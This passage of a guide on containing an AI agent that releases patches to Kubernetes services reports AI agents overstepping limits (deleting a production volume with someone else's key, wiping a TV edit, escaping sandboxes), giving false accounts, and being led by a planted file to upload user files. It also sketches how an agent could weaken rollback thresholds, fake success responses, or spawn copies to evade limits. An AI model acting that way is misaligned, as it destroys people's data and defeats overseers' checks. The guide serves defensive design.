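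The release program must be able to update the order service but must not be able to delete volumes, databases or backups. Withholding the delete permission isn't enough. According to the Kubernetes documentation, permission to create workloads implicitly gives access to many other resources in the same namespace (a named section of a cluster). A program that can start any container could attach the order database's disk to one and erase the files from inside, without needing the Kubernetes delete permission.

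Some permissions also let an account increase its own rights. Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC* gives several examples, including `bind`, which lets an account assign roles it doesn't hold. The release program shouldn't have any of these permissions.

### An admission rule for the order service

When a program requests a change, Kubernetes first checks which account sent the request and whether that account may make this type of request. Admission control then examines the request's contents and can reject it. The example in Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* rejects any request that would give a service more than five copies. A rule can also compare the service's new description with its existing one, according to Lens' *Admission Policies*.

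The shop could use this rule for its order service:

**An unattended change may go ahead only if the release program requests it, it replaces the image and alters nothing else, and the new image is in the shop's registry, has a digest in its address and carries the test system's signature.**

The rule gives these results for three requests from the release program:

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
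| Replace the image with a signed one, named by digest | Accept | Only the image changes |
| Do the same and double the memory limit, because the patched library needs more | Reject | The memory limit changes too, so a person has to approve |
| Do the same and attach the order database's disk | Reject | The new container could read or erase every order |

The second request is harmless, and rejecting it delays a security patch. The shop could add an exception for small increases in memory, but each exception makes the rule harder to check. The rule covers only changes to the service, so it wouldn't block a request to delete the order volume, as in the PocketOS case. That request has to fail because the release program lacks permission to delete storage.

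Kubernetes' built-in rules can check everything here except the signature. According to training notes from KodeKloud, these rules are suited to checking the contents of a request, while checks that need outside information belong in a separate program.

A rule has no effect until someone creates a binding, which specifies where the rule applies and what happens when a request breaks it. Kubernetes' *Explore Validating and Mutating Admission Policies* lists three actions: Audit records the violation, Warn sends the requester a warning, and Deny rejects the request. The shop could use Audit for a few weeks to find legitimate changes that the rule would block, then switch to Deny. Anyone who can change the binding from Deny to Warn can stop the rule from blocking requests, so neither the agent nor the release program should have permission to edit it.

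The rule should apply to every account that can change the order service, except for programs with their own rules and an emergency account for engineers. If it applied only to the release program, an agent could get around it by finding someone else's key, as the PocketOS agent did. Engineers need the emergency account because a mistake in the rule could block a rollback. Before relying on the rule, the shop should test a rollback under it.

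### Limiting the number of changes at once

An admission rule examines one request at a time, so it is poorly suited to counting the releases under way, and the release program has to count them instead. If the program updates one service an hour, an alarm can stop a bad patch early, and all 40 services are still finished in 40 hours, within CISA's three-day deadline.

The limit should be in the release program and not in the agent's instructions, because an agent can ignore instructions, as Lemkin found.

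### A halt command outside the agent's reach

A halt command should remove the agent's ability to make changes, not ask it to stop. The shop's command could do this in three steps:

1. Block all merges by the agent, so that no new changes enter the queue.
2. Remove the release program's permission to update services, so that Kubernetes refuses its next request.
3. Have a separate rollback program finish or undo any release that is only partly complete.

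Cancelling the keys alone may be slower, because some systems accept a cancelled key until it expires. The rollback program needs its own account, or the halt would disable it too and leave some customers on a faulty version. Neither the agent nor the release program should be able to lift the halt. The shop should test the halt command during an ordinary release and time it.

No engineer could have halted the PocketOS agent within nine seconds. A halt command can interrupt a series of changes, but preventing a single disastrous change requires restricting the agent's permissions and delaying its actions.

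### Backups the agent cannot delete

Backups should be in a different account from production, preferably with a different provider. A backup program can read the live data and save copies that production accounts have no permission to change. The storage system should also prevent anyone from deleting a backup before a fixed date.

A delay on deletion has to last long enough for somebody to notice that the data is missing. If an agent deleted a volume on Friday evening, Railway's 48-hour delay would end on Sunday evening. The shop would notice a missing order database immediately, but perhaps not a missing archive of last year's invoices. Replit keeps removed production databases for seven days, which would be a better minimum for the shop.

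Such a delay doesn't help if the agent deletes the rows in a database but not the database itself. The shop then needs a recent backup. If it takes 600 orders an hour and makes a backup every hour, it could lose up to 600 orders, while a three-month-old copy like the one Crane had to use would be missing more than a million. The shop also needs to practise restoring its backups so that it can find any that don't work before an emergency. Losses of this kind have continued since PocketOS. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to the production server wiped a TV show's finished season.

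### Logs the agent cannot edit

The cluster can record each request and the account that made it, and immediately send the record to storage that the agent can't change. Otherwise the agent could remove evidence of its own actions, as in the Five Eyes scenario where an agent cleans up the firewall logs.

A separate log is also more reliable than the agent's explanation. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had deleted the volume, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken, which Crane called a confession. A model writes such an answer after the event, so it may not describe what caused the action. Replit's agent gave a false answer about something much easier to check than the cause of an action.

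Anthropic warns that if hidden instructions have misled an agent into sending data out, the request log shows only a successful, authorised request. The shop should therefore also save what the agent read before it acted. Isolation can also make monitoring harder. The virtual machine that contains Cowork keeps out companies' security-monitoring software, so administrators have to retrieve records afterwards instead of watching live.

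### Protecting tests, alarms and rollback thresholds

The case for releasing a patch unattended depends on the checks that would stop a bad one. An agent whose goal is to get a patch released can succeed by improving the patch or by weakening the checks, and it doesn't need to be malicious to weaken them. Anthropic reports that its models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, and that more capable models are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

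Suppose the pipeline rolls back any version that fails more than 1% of requests, and a patch raises failures to 3%. If the agent changes the limit to 5%, the patch goes out to everyone. The pipeline also records a successful release instead of a rollback, so this class of patches looks safer than it is and is more likely to keep its unattended status.

The shop can keep its release tests, alarm settings and thresholds in a separate repository that the agent has no permission to change. Sometimes a good patch requires a different test, for example because the repaired library now rejects a type of file it used to accept. The agent can propose the new test, but a person should approve it before the pipeline uses it to test the patch.

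Even when the settings are protected, an agent that edits the order service can change what the service reports, for instance by making a failed payment return a success message. The reported error rate would then fall even though customers couldn't pay. At least some of the alarms should therefore use figures from outside the service, such as the payment provider's count of completed payments.

### Harmful changes that the rules permit

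The shop's admission rule restricts only the kind of change, so it would admit a signed image that charges every customer the wrong price. The tests and the canary are still needed to check whether a particular change is good.

Permission to replace a service's image also lets the agent use that service's access to data. The order service has to be able to write to the order database, so any code in its image can do so too. An agent that can't delete the database's disk could still write a patch that blanks every delivery address. The shop can limit the damage by giving the service a database account that can't remove whole tables, but the service must still be able to change orders. This is another reason for a person to read agent-written code before it is merged.

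Anthropic had a similar problem with Cowork's network rules, which allowed connections to Anthropic's own servers because the product can't work without them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's key to those servers. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter let the files through because they were going to an approved destination. Anthropic now also checks that each request uses the key it issued for that session. The company concluded that allowing a destination means allowing everything a program can do there.

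A fixed set of tools makes an agent's possible actions easier to review, but the agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong service or at the wrong time. Abdelwahab is therefore too optimistic in saying that the fixed set in Railway's new connection for AI tools means an agent can't "go rogue".

### Several agents acting together

Limiting each agent may not limit what a group of agents can do together. If each agent may update five services an hour, eight agents can update all forty of the shop's services within the hour. Or suppose the shop has three nodes and uses one agent to update kernels, another for the container engine and a third for network software. Each may take one node out of service at a time. If all three start at once on different nodes, the shop has no nodes left in service, although every agent has kept to its limit.

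An agent that can start copies of itself, each with its own allowance of changes, would get around any limit set per agent. The release program should therefore count changes made by all agents, people and ordinary updaters together, and allow only one node to be out of service at a time.

If one agent can write patches and another can approve them, together they can release code that no person has seen. Hostile text that misleads the first agent may also mislead the second, particularly if both use the same model. Anthropic warns of a related risk when an agent trusts another agent's report more than the original text. For example, a helper agent might read a library's hostile release notes and report that the update needs no tests, and the main agent might accept this because it came from another agent.

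The shop should treat a report from one agent to another as no more trustworthy than whatever the first agent read.
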